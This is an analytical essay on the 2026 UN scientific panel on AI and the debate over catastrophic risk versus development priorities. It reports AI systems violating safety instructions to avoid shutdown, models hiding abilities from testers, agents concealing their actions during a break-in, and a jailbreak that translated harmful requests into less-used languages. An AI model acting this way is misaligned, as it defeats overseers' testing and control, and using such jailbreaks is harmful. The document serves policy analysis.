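The executive summary gives more prominence to catastrophic risk than the headings do. The longest of its three paragraphs on risk is about future dangers. In it, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that AI's capabilities are improving faster than methods for managing the risks, and that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The panel also mentioned novices who might misuse AI in fields such as biotechnology, and AI systems that violated their safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down.

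Two of the eight findings go into detail. On measurement, the panel explained that safety tests can mislead because a model may recognise that it is being tested and hide a dangerous ability, either because someone told it to or of its own accord. For example, if testers ask a model to find weaknesses in a bank's software and it fails on purpose, they may approve its release, and the bank may not discover the ability until a criminal uses it. Governments have few ways to check, because they mostly see the test data that developers choose to share.

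The panel found that current oversight cannot adequately manage the risk of losing control of AI agents. Developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, and some forecasters expect this to speed up progress. Agents outperformed human researchers on a set of AI research tasks when the work took up to two hours, but they succeeded less often on eight-hour tasks. The panel described such results as a lower bound on what agents can do, because models had improved since the tests.

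The panel also gave more than a page to the ability of models such as Anthropic's Mythos to find flaws in software. Within weeks, these models had found a 27-year-old flaw that would let a remote attacker crash a machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The Firefox web browser received 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The models' developers restricted access because an attacker could use the same ability to break into systems.

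A count of headings misses much of this because the panel often discussed several subjects under one heading. The table lists the finding on the AI divide under development, for example, but in it the panel warned that the loss of safeguards in adapted open-weight models matters more as the models become capable of threatening national infrastructure. The finding on AI agents is in the frontier column, but part of it is about faster scientific research. Counting every finding in which the panel discussed dangerous misuse of advanced models or loss of control raises the total from two to four of the eight, adding the findings on concentration and the AI divide.

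Reading for emphasis can also mislead, because an alarming sentence is easier to remember than a dull page. The word "catastrophic" appears only twice before the references. The panel also covered catastrophic risks unevenly. It discussed cyberattacks and loss of control at some length but gave biological attack only a few sentences, although a pandemic could kill far more people than most cyberattacks. It listed biological attack as an evidence gap, mentioned it briefly elsewhere, and said that military misuse of chemical and biological technology was outside its mandate.

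The space that biological attack lacked went more to rights, information, culture and children than to development. Those subjects take up about five of the 18 pages on the seven subject areas, while the economy and AI's uses in health, farming and education together take up about three. Countries outside the Global South were also concerned about children and information. At the June briefing, Luxembourg's only question was about children, and Latvia asked whether the report would cover generative AI's effects on the integrity of information.

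### The launch and its coverage

According to an automatic transcript from the UN, Ressa offered three headlines at the launch on 1 July: AI's progress is not slowing, power is concentrating, and control is not guaranteed. Bengio repeated the warning about catastrophic outcomes and spoke at length about AI that designs its own successors. He said some people at AI companies think this could be 18 months to two years away, but that he did not know whether it would happen.

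In the press release that the UN (2026) issued that day, the co-chairs used stronger language than the panel had used in the report. Bengio said science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users. Ressa, the co-chair from the Global South, said the risks "to our species" were too high. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, spoke about divides instead. On its web page for the report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns above all that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities.

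Coverage of the report opened with different concerns. Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) began with the lack of any guarantee against catastrophic harm. Its wording is closer to Bengio's statement in the press release than to the report. Pakistan's Express Tribune carried the story, so readers in the Global South also saw this version. Euronews' *Window to control AI is closing and it could widen inequality* (2026) put both control of AI and inequality in its headline. *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance, Investment*, from the Nigerian press-freedom group Media Rights Agenda, began with the warning that countries would not share the benefits fairly without investment and cooperation.

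These stories are better evidence of what editors thought their readers would care about than of how the panel divided its attention. The journalists at the launch were not mainly interested in catastrophe. Five of the ten who asked questions asked about the concentration of power or the gap between countries. One of the five, a Reuters reporter, was surprised that the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank had not shown more concern about the gap.

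An Al Jazeera reporter asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before their release. Bengio replied that making recommendations was not the panel's role. The panel could therefore describe the danger of a model that deceives its testers, but it could not tell governments to ban the model's release. A reader who judged the panel's concern about catastrophic risk or the AI divide by the measures it proposed would underestimate that concern.

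### The two briefs issued by December

By early December 2026, the panel had issued two thematic briefs:

- **21 September:** loss of control over AI agents, after the break-in at Hugging Face.
- **November:** building countries' AI capacity. UNIN dates its summary 20 November, and Xinhua reported on the brief two days later.

Neither subject was on the July list, and the panel had not issued a brief on any of the subjects listed. The list was therefore a poor guide to what the panel would do next.

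The September brief is the best evidence that wide membership has not made the panel avoid catastrophic risk. Members reluctant to discuss the subject could have started with child safety, which was already on the list. Still, the break-in had made loss of control hard to ignore, and two briefs are too few to show a pattern. The panel's 2027 briefs could focus on either development or security.

### How the AI Safety Report changed

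The July report was the UN panel's first, so it cannot show on its own whether attention has moved. The AI Safety Report has had two full editions, and the second moved towards frontier risks. The UK government had said the second edition would build on the content of the first. Bengio and his colleagues did so, but they also cut several subjects.

| Subject | January 2025 edition | February 2026 edition |
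|---|---|---|
| Work | Chapter | Chapter |
| Global divide in AI research | Chapter | No separate chapter |
| Market concentration | Chapter | No separate chapter |
| Bias, environment, privacy and copyright | A chapter each | No separate chapters |
| Human autonomy | No separate chapter | Chapter |
| Cyberattacks | Chapter | Chapter |
| Biological and chemical attacks | Chapter | Chapter |
| Loss of control | Chapter | Chapter |

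The 2025 edition had 13 chapters on particular risks, and the 2026 edition has eight. Both have chapters on cyberattacks, on biological and chemical attacks, and on loss of control, so the share of risk chapters on these three subjects rose from 23% to 38%. As with the UN panel's headings, this is a measure of the report's structure rather than its word count.

Work, the research divide and market concentration were the three subjects closest to developing countries' requests, but only work kept its chapter. The chapter on the research divide had covered the concentration of AI research in a few countries, and the chapter on market concentration had examined what happens when many organisations depend on the same few systems. If hospitals in 30 countries use one company's model, a single fault could affect them all. Bengio and colleagues still addressed inequality in 2026, reporting that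 fewer than 10% of people probably used AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

A government that relied only on the AI Safety Report would therefore have less information about the AI divide than it had a year earlier. The UN panel now covers that subject, which was one reason for the report's narrower scope. Catastrophic risk has not lost coverage across the two bodies, since the AI Safety Report still has chapters on it and the UN panel has also assessed deception, cyberattacks and loss of control.

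### What governments asked for in June

The co-chairs briefed the General Assembly on 19 June, too late for governments to have much influence on the text, but governments' statements show what they wanted from the panel. Four blocs, 30 countries and the Holy See spoke, according to UN Transcripts, and the United States did not. None of the 35 speakers used the word "catastrophic".

Most developing countries wanted the panel to examine the AI divide, and many mentioned the same obstacles: computing power, data, skills and money. Bangladesh asked about job losses in clothing factories, farming, freelancing and outsourcing. Nepal wanted AI's environmental footprint to become a core priority. Costa Rica said that Latin America and the Caribbean must not become merely a source of data or a testing ground for technology from elsewhere. Bengio said at the launch that the AI divide had clearly been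 very central in governments' minds.

Richer countries hardly pushed the panel towards catastrophic risk, though one would expect them to have done so if the Global South had been pulling it away. The European Union proposed nine thematic briefs, on recent developments in AI, the environment, human rights, education, work, children, cybersecurity, malicious use by non-state actors, and AI's benefits for development and well-being. The briefs on cybersecurity and malicious use could cover some catastrophic risks, but none was about loss of control. South Korea wanted evidence, not fear, to drive governance. France told the panel not to be scared of sounding the alarm but did not specify a danger.

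Three governments (Algeria, Romania and Russia) spoke directly about AI systems becoming autonomous or improving themselves. Romania said that preventing AI from becoming autonomous was a good objective, but that protecting the truth was more important. Russia raised both digital inequality and human control of AI in the same statement. It wanted the panel to work primarily for the "global majority", a term for the world outside the West, and to help overcome digital inequality. It also asked how people could keep oversight of AI that helps to create the next generation of models.

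Poland and Latvia asked which risks were most serious or least appreciated. Bengio replied that the world's blind spot was how differently AI might develop. He said progress could stop or continue at its current rate, and countries should prepare for both.

Britain's delegate asked how the panel would avoid duplicating the AI Safety Report, and wanted it to concentrate on core scientific questions, including how AI spreads and enters critical sectors. If the panel did this, it would leave much of the detailed work on catastrophic risk to Bengio's other team, which produces the AI Safety Report. Someone who read only the UN's reports might then wrongly conclude that interest in catastrophic risk had declined, when the work was being done elsewhere.

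### Is wider membership the cause?

Membership could matter through the experts who wrote the report and through the governments that gave them their mandate. Nineteen of the panel's 40 members are nationals of G77 countries, counting the two from China. The most direct evidence that the panel's makeup affected its discussions comes from Ressa, who told the Assembly that the debate had ranged from risks to opportunities and that the global majority had "a very deep voice" in looking for opportunities. She added that the scientists also knew the dangers.

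This is consistent with Southern members having won more space for health, farming and languages, but it does not show that they wanted less on catastrophic risk. Ressa said differences between nations had not been the hardest part of reaching agreement. Members could have recorded a dissent at the end of the report, and none did. However, outsiders cannot check who argued for what, because the panel strictly limits access to its meetings and documents. A draft in which members had cut a long passage on biological attacks would be much better evidence than anything now public.

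The need for agreement may have mattered more than nationality. Ressa explained that 40 scientists who must agree "build toward the center", and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. Ressa called the result the floor of the panel's concern. Suppose ten members think a severe loss of control is likely within five years, 20 are unsure and ten doubt it. They can all agree that reliable methods of control are lacking, but they are unlikely to agree on a probability. Forty scientists from Europe and North America would have the same problem, because researchers there disagree about the danger too.

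The 2026 edition of the AI Safety Report had advisers from developing countries and still narrowed its scope to emerging risks, so participation by developing countries is evidently compatible with a focus on frontier AI. But the comparison with the UN panel is only partial, because advisers have less say than authors, and the panel's Southern experts are authors who helped to choose its subjects. The comparison would be fairer if the AI Safety Report had a similar mix of authors and needed all of them to agree.

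#### The mandate and the evidence

The mandate better explains the breadth of the UN report. Because the UN asks for opportunities and impacts as well as risks, members had to write about clinics and classrooms even if they thought loss of control was more important. The ban on military subjects also kept some catastrophic risks out of the report, whatever the members wanted.

The UN's wide membership did affect the report, in that governments wrote the mandate and most of them belong to the G77. But the G77 failed to get its list of themes into the resolution, and the word "opportunities" was already in the facilitators' first proposal. Oweke points out that governments need assessments that take account of political realities if they are to base policy on them. A report only about catastrophe might not have met that need for Bangladesh, even if it had for Britain.

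The panel can use only existing research, which also limits what it can establish about dangers that have not yet happened. Bengio warned delegates that some of the evidence they wanted did not exist yet. This probably explains part of the short treatment of biological attacks, but it does not explain all of it, because the AI Safety Report had enough material for a chapter.

#### A shared chair

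Bengio is a prominent voice on catastrophic risk and has reason to keep the subject in the UN report, but he may see less need to cover it there because he also chairs the AI Safety Report, which covers it more fully. Ressa told the British delegate that the UN panel had relied on the AI Safety Report's synthesis of AI's impacts and risks. The panel cites it repeatedly, for instance on AI systems whose behaviour diverges from human goals.

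Without Bengio, the panel might have written less about loss of control, or more because it could not rely on his other project. But the members chose their themes together, and no single member could veto the majority's view.

#### Summits and national policy

The emphasis of international meetings had shifted away from safety before the UN panel existed. Britain called the Bletchley meeting an AI Safety Summit. France hosted an AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, with India as co-chair, and India held its AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later. The New Delhi declaration contained little about safety. India and France both had a large part in this change, but the panel's 40 members had none, because they were appointed after "safety" was dropped from the summit's title.

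American and European policy was moving in the same direction. JD Vance, the US vice-president, told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. That month, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the European Commission said it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm from AI. Despite its new name, the British institute continued to study biological misuse and cyberattacks. All of this happened six months before the General Assembly created the panel, so the panel's membership cannot have caused it.

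It is harder to show that these policies influenced the panel. Its members serve in a personal capacity, so the two Americans do not represent the US government, which voted against their appointment. The summits have not moved steadily away from safety, either. Xinhua reported that Barbados, a G77 member, co-hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety with the UN on 23 November 2026.

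## How have advocates of each emphasis answered the other?

People who want international assessors to focus on development have seldom debated face to face with those who want them to focus on catastrophic risk. At the UN, delegates read short prepared statements. Critics published articles, and the panel's co-chairs answered the questions they had time for. Even so, the same few arguments recur, and most have received a reply.

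### Would a narrower agenda make better use of experts?

At the June 2026 briefing, Britain's delegate argued for a narrower agenda, asking the UN panel to focus on core scientific questions and not to repeat the AI Safety Report's work. Few people can judge whether an AI agent is hiding its abilities from testers, and if one of them spends a week editing a passage on crop advice, the work on agents may have to wait.

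The panel's schedule partly supports this. Bengio said most members attended two or three meetings a week, and Ressa said they had all given much more time than they expected, according to UN Transcripts. If each of the 40 members had joined only one of the seven working groups, the groups would have averaged fewer than six people.

But cutting subjects would free up less expertise than it seems. The panel includes doctors, lawyers and economists as well as computer scientists, and a doctor who no longer had to write about clinics could not take over the work on AI agents. Cutting subjects would mainly save some of the time everyone spends in joint meetings and agreeing on the final text.

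India gave the main reply at the same briefing, saying that the panel's terms reflected a "carefully negotiated balance among diverse priorities" and that keeping this balance was essential for governments to have confidence in the work and feel it was theirs. A health minister in Dhaka, for example, may not read as far as the warning about AI agents if the report doesn't cover hospitals. Pakistan similarly wanted the development side of AI "fully reflected".

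The argument about trust is plausible, but nobody has tested it by comparing how governments use broad and narrow reports. The United States voted against the panel's members despite its broad scope. Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria have sent advisers to the narrower AI Safety Report, so some developing countries evidently value it. But only 29 of the UN's 193 members sent an adviser, and India's argument is about the countries that did not.

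### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harm?

A week after the panel published its July report, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticised it for the opposite reason. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) asked why the panel had given such prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk and covered the harms of existing systems in much less depth. A count of the report's headings suggests the opposite, but the executive summary fits their description.

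Critics of the panel's emphasis on frontier AI pointed out that it matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. They complained that the panel had not explained how it ranked its subjects, so readers could not tell whether it had judged frontier AI to be most important or simply had influential members who study it. They did not doubt those members' integrity. Bengio's account in June does not settle the question, because he did not explain how the members had compared, say, AI agents with informal work.

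Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the panel's definition of AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio argues that this wording hides the people who design and train the systems, and that governments may copy the mistake into their policies. For example, a regulator who reads that engineers tested an AI agent without adequate barriers knows whom to question, while one who reads only that the agent broke into a company does not.

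Warnings about loss of control need not lead readers to think of dangerous behaviour as something AI simply does, a view that could benefit companies. At the July launch, Bengio said that AI is "not some God-given thing", and that people develop it under rules and incentives they can change, according to the United Nations transcript. In its September brief on the Hugging Face break-in, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. Companies are responsible for both security and training.

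### Do warnings of catastrophe serve large companies?

flyingpenguin's blog post *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI* accuses the panel of repeating AI companies' marketing. A company that calls its model too dangerous to sell freely is also telling customers that the model is powerful. The panel's passage on dangerous cyber capabilities relied on two Anthropic pages and a post from Mozilla, which takes part in Anthropic's Glasswing programme. Tucker and colleagues made the broader criticism that the panel relied heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them for its claims about what AI can do, even though it had warned that developers run many of the safety tests on their own systems.

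This is a good reason to want independent tests, but it does not show that the claims were false. Firefox's code is public, so outsiders can check part of the evidence.

People who make the commercial argument also treat AI companies as if they all wanted the same thing. The Chinese newspaper Global Times reported that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that there was a 0% chance of the world ending in 2030 and called spreading panic irresponsible (陈 [Chen], 2026, *AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥*). Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone who trains large models, so it could lose a lot of money if governments limited training.

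The claim that talk of catastrophe serves "large companies" is too general. Some developers may gain from fear, for instance if it leads to safety rules that smaller rivals cannot afford, but official alarm about powerful models has already hurt Anthropic. Tucker and colleagues recount that in June 2026 an order from the US Department of Commerce forced the company to disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for 18 days.

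### Who has the least protection?

The other reply is that poorer countries have more to lose from a catastrophe because they are less able to protect themselves. Bengio told the General Assembly that the most advanced AI systems now allow non-experts to launch cyberattacks, and that attackers could target software used all over the world. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that the capacity to act on evidence of AI's risks is unevenly distributed, and that most governments depend on systems they cannot inspect.

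Suppose an attacker uses AI to find a flaw in a records program that hospitals use in both Oslo and Lilongwe. The hospital in Oslo has security staff who install a fix the same night, and backups in case the fix comes too late. The hospital in Lilongwe may have a single technician for all its equipment, and could lose access to its patients' records for weeks. In a pandemic, Malawi would also have fewer intensive-care beds than Norway and would probably wait longer for a vaccine.

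Uganda's delegate came close to making this argument in June, calling the panel "a critical global early warning system" and asking for assessments that would let every government anticipate risks. Uganda's other requests were about data, profits and farming, so it evidently saw no conflict between the two emphases.

The difference in protection does not make a catastrophe more likely. It shows that catastrophic risk is not a concern only for rich countries, but not how many pages the panel should give it. It also supports part of the case for studying present harm, because a second technician in Lilongwe would help against the ordinary criminals who already attack hospitals, even if a much worse attack never came.

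### Should two bodies divide the work?

One way to settle the argument is to give each emphasis its own report. In 2024, experts convened by the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford researchers suggested pairing a broad assessment led by the UN with an independent report on the risks of advanced AI, which is roughly what governments now have.

Morse and colleagues instead proposed dividing the work among four groups within the UN panel. Each group would have 15 to 20 experts and publish its own report, with an update six months later. The group on capabilities and risks would draw on the work of government AI safety institutes, which test advanced models. A separate committee would combine the groups' findings in the annual report.

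This plan would have two advantages over the present panel. The working groups would have 60 to 80 experts between them, so a specialist in biological attacks would not have to take time from a specialist in schools. Each group could also release a preliminary draft once its own members approved it, so a dispute about access to chips would not hold up a warning about AI agents. But the plan would cost more, and the General Assembly gave the panel no budget of its own.

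Either kind of division gives governments more to read. Switzerland asked in June for "synergies rather than fragmentation" among the many AI initiatives. According to the Global Network Initiative, Egriselda López, the Salvadoran ambassador who co-chaired the first Global Dialogue, later said developing countries needed help to avoid being overwhelmed by a fragmented landscape. An official in a small foreign ministry who has time for one report will probably choose the UN's and may miss most of the research on loss of control.

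The subjects are also hard to separate. Bengio explained in June that companies want AI agents to work for long periods without supervision, because an agent that needs a person to check it every five minutes saves little labour. The same autonomy that makes an agent productive can therefore put an accounts clerk out of work and make the agent harder to control. An economist estimating how many jobs are at risk and a safety researcher assessing how far agents can act alone both have to study how well agents handle long tasks.

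Dividing the work also affects who has a say. Governments nominate advisers to the AI Safety Report, but its writers make the final decisions about its content. If the UN panel left catastrophic risk entirely to that report, developing countries would have less influence over the assessment of the dangers from which they are least protected.

### Funding ties

In 2026 the dispute over emphasis widened to include the panel's funding. The panel listed its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. Tucker and colleagues described the fund as rooted in technology-sector wealth, and noted that the panel gave no amounts or conditions for the donations and published no declarations of its members' interests. They also found it awkward that a panel that warns about the concentration of AI in rich countries depends on three of them for money.

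Tucker and colleagues stressed that this is not evidence of capture, and compared the UN panel with other scientific bodies. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. At the IPCC, a standing committee reviews confidential declarations. Tucker and colleagues preferred the European Medicines Agency's approach for the UN panel, together with pooled funding and rules on when members must step aside. They do not oppose the idea of the panel, since Dignum, one of the group, sat on the advisory body that proposed it.

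Ressa had told the General Assembly three weeks earlier that members disclose conflicts of interest on a continuing basis. This rule may work well, but outsiders cannot check the disclosures.

In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, Ahmed (2026) reported on 25 September that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. Such ties could lead the panel to write more about loss of control if its donors fear human extinction, or to criticize an AI company less if its donors have money in that company.

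Four days earlier, the panel had published a brief that criticised both the security around OpenAI's agents and how companies train them. The criticism is hard to reconcile with a wish to protect OpenAI. It does not rule out the other suspicion, that money has led the panel to focus on loss of control, although the break-in at Hugging Face was reason enough to choose that subject. Itemised declarations would help readers judge.

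### The argument about "apocalyptic" language

On the day the panel published that brief, members also spoke at an event in New York. A journalist asked about recent warnings from people in the industry. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, had said that the people building AI thought it might wipe out humanity before the end of the decade, according to *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026), an AFP report carried by New Vision.

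Joëlle Barral, a panel member and an executive at Google DeepMind, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful" and that scientists should work out what they do and do not know. Ressa complained that people had for too long treated AI risk as either the end of everything or nothing to worry about. Bengio wanted to separate what scientists know from plausible extrapolations that experts still dispute. He added that people who shout invite others to shout back.

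The speakers objected to the tone and certainty of the warnings about catastrophic risk. They were not playing down the risk itself, though the headline alone might have given that impression, and Bengio said that the discussion should include how severe the risks are. Barral's employer develops frontier AI, so people may reasonably discount her remark. Bengio's is harder to dismiss on those grounds, since he had spent the summer warning that science could not rule out catastrophic harm.

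Bengio's distinction between fact and extrapolation could help both sides. An assessor can report as fact that agents broke into Hugging Face, and as extrapolation that more capable agents may escape human control altogether. The same distinction applies to claims about development. Researchers have established that computing power is concentrated in two countries, but not that a country which misses the next few years can never catch up.

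### Civil society and governments in Geneva

Two networks of civil-society groups, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, made the most radical case for a different emphasis just before the first Global Dialogue. The Forum has 45 member organisations and the Alliance has 26, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*. In their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* of 3 July 2026, the two networks argued that AI had strengthened "neocolonial structures of development". They said that communities in the South supply labour, minerals, land, energy and water to the AI industry but have no power over it.

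They asked the Dialogue to commit to five things:

- ending "AI extractivism"
- applying the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, which comes from environmental law and means that all countries share a duty but the richer ones must do more
- tackling corporate impunity in the data and AI industries
- designing rules on data that are fair worldwide
- investing in public computing power for the world

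None of the five demands deals directly with catastrophic risk. The demand about corporate impunity comes closest, because a company that expected to pay for damage its agents caused would have more reason to secure them. A campaigner for data workers in Nairobi and a researcher who fears loss of control could both support a law making developers liable, though they would want it to cover different harms.

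CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva, with more than 60 ministers. The themes CADE picks out from the summary are the AI divide, capacity and infrastructure, human rights, children and international cooperation. These are similar to what governments had asked of the panel in June, so Bengio's and Ressa's warnings at the launch five days earlier do not seem to have changed the topics discussed.

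The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) echoed the G77's description of AI as "first and foremost" a matter of development. The Centre warned that countries without the means to build or govern AI could come to depend on foreign systems, including some that companies trained on those countries' own data. It also said a handful of large economies should not decide the rules alone.

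The Dialogue's other co-chair, Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, said in an interview before the meeting that developing countries fear AI is advancing so fast that those left behind may never recover (allAfrica, *Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'*, 2026). In the same article, Bengio repeated his warning about catastrophic harm. Both men were worried about speed and irreversible damage. A government that takes both concerns seriously faces a hard choice between adopting AI faster to catch up and adopting it more slowly to stay safe.

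### Ressa and Tadesse

Maria Ressa fits neither camp. She told the General Assembly that her country, a developing one, wants to be neither left behind nor harmed. She focuses mainly on a harm that is already happening, the spread of lies online. She described receiving an average of 90 hate messages an hour, followed by a government campaign to jail her.

She also supports strict limits on the most dangerous AI. In a speech at the UN in September 2025, she announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines, whose signatories urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do. Bengio signed it too. A year later she was warning against apocalyptic talk, although she herself calls the state of public information an "Armageddon".

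These positions are consistent. A red line is a rule about conduct, and a government can support one without believing that extinction is likely. On disinformation, according to The Sociable's *AI erodes information integrity, weakens shared reality required for public trust*, Ressa said at the July launch that governments should regulate the systems that manipulate people rather than police individual posts. In both cases she wants rules for how companies build and use AI, which Salvaggio also found missing from the panel's definition.

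Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, the panel member from Microsoft's lab in Kenya, is also hard to assign to one side. Like many advocates of development, he wants African countries to start from local problems, but he works for one of the large American companies that the civil-society networks blame. In a September interview with UN News, which Global Issues republished, he wanted governments, universities and technology companies to share what they know, and African countries to learn from one another "instead of each starting from scratch". He did not treat foreign companies as the obstacle.

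Tadesse also said that Africa does not have much time to wait, though he was referring to the chance to benefit from AI, not the danger of losing control of it. His method would work for safety too. A ministry could first list the failures that would hurt its people most, such as a collapse of mobile payments, and then decide which systems to test and what equipment to buy.

### Do both sides need the same evidence?

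Some people hope to end the dispute by showing that research on development and research on catastrophic risk overlap. Three cases suggest that the two partly overlap.

#### Unsafe answers in less-used languages

Safeguards can fail when people use a language that developers have neglected. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) machine-translated 520 harmful English requests and gave them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. They translated the answers back into English to see whether the model had helped. GPT-4 gave harmful help with fewer than 1% of the requests in English. An attacker who tried each request in Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani would have got harmful help with 79% of them in at least one of those languages.

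GPT-4 is now very old, so these figures are weak evidence of how often current models fail. The problem persists, though, since the UN panel still noted it in 2026.

A development official would worry about a Zulu-speaking teenager who asks a chatbot about self-harm and gets a dangerous answer, while a security researcher would worry about an attacker who uses a translation program to make dangerous requests in Zulu. Both need native speakers to write or check the test questions, and developers to publish the results for each language. The tests are not identical, because a model can refuse every dangerous request in Zulu and still give bad medical advice. But the same speakers could write both sets, and the two agendas overlap most in this case.

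#### Open-weight models

The panel found, in a passage that McNeil quotes, that countries relying on foreign models and cloud services may gain access to AI but lose practical control over its safeguards and how well it suits them. Open-weight models reduce that dependence. In June, China asked for more open technology and said the world did not want "an AI iron curtain". The danger of open-weight models is that a developer cannot recall one after people have downloaded it.

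Both sides need to know what a given model adds. A health ministry would compare an adapted open model with a closed one on cost and on how well each answers its patients' questions. A biosecurity team would compare how far novices get in planning an attack using the model versus an ordinary search engine. If a model did well in the first study and gave novices no real help in the second, nobody would have much reason to oppose its release.

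The evidence cannot settle every case. Suppose a model helps a laboratory in Dakar design treatments for a local disease, but the same knowledge of biology lets it help an amateur make a virus more dangerous. Even if researchers measured both effects perfectly, governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept for how much benefit. The people who benefit might also live in different countries from the people in danger.

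#### AI for cyber-defence

Developers have given only selected partners access to some of the models that are best at finding software flaws. Some of the benefits spread anyway. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, users in Kampala and California get the same update.

Giving selected partners access to the strongest models does not help with software that none of them maintains. If a local firm wrote the Ugandan tax authority's payment system, nobody may have checked it with those models. An attacker who later obtained a similar model could find flaws that the authority had no chance to fix. Wider access would help the authority defend itself, but the model could also leak from any new partner.

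Both sides need to know which organisations have access to the model, what software they have examined, and how long fixes take to reach computers in different countries. If most fixes reached Malawi within a week, limited access would look more acceptable. If they took a year, developers could examine important foreign systems themselves and send the owners a list of flaws without handing over the model.

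A single government can also decide who has access. The American order in June applied worldwide, so any foreign user of Mythos 5 lost access as well, and a security team abroad that depended on the model would have had no say.

### Where the agendas still compete

Money is one point of conflict. According to the UN, when a South African journalist asked how the UN would support the panel when it had no resources, António Guterres said he was sure there would be ways to find funding. The panel did find donors, but Bengio still asked governments in his June briefing to pay for more in-person meetings. He said a retreat in Madrid in April had been vital to finishing the report on time.

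Governments also disagree about what to fund outside the panel. Britain said in June that it supported capacity building, particularly access to expertise, evaluation methods and shared tools "rather than infrastructure alone". Many developing countries had asked for infrastructure, and the civil-society networks want public computing power. Britain's preference would be cheaper, because a team that tests models needs far fewer chips than a national computing centre. It would also do more for safety, but less for a start-up in Nairobi that cannot afford to rent chips.

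The panel's time and the length of its reports are harder to expand than its budget. It could hire more support staff, but it has only 40 members, and they must agree on the text. A longer annual report would have room for both jobs and biological attacks, but fewer ministers would read all of it. Thematic briefs also take up members' time, so those who spend October on a brief about clothing factories cannot also spend it on one about deceptive AI.

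Even with shared evidence, the panel would have to decide which subjects to write about first. Bengio suggested in June that the stakes should guide governments' decisions, because some risks are very high and others more manageable. If the panel ranked its subjects that way, a small chance of a pandemic that killed millions could come before the near certainty that some call-centre workers will lose their jobs. India's request for equal attention to benefits implies a different rule. The panel could publish the rule it uses, as Tucker and colleagues proposed, so that governments could debate the rule directly.
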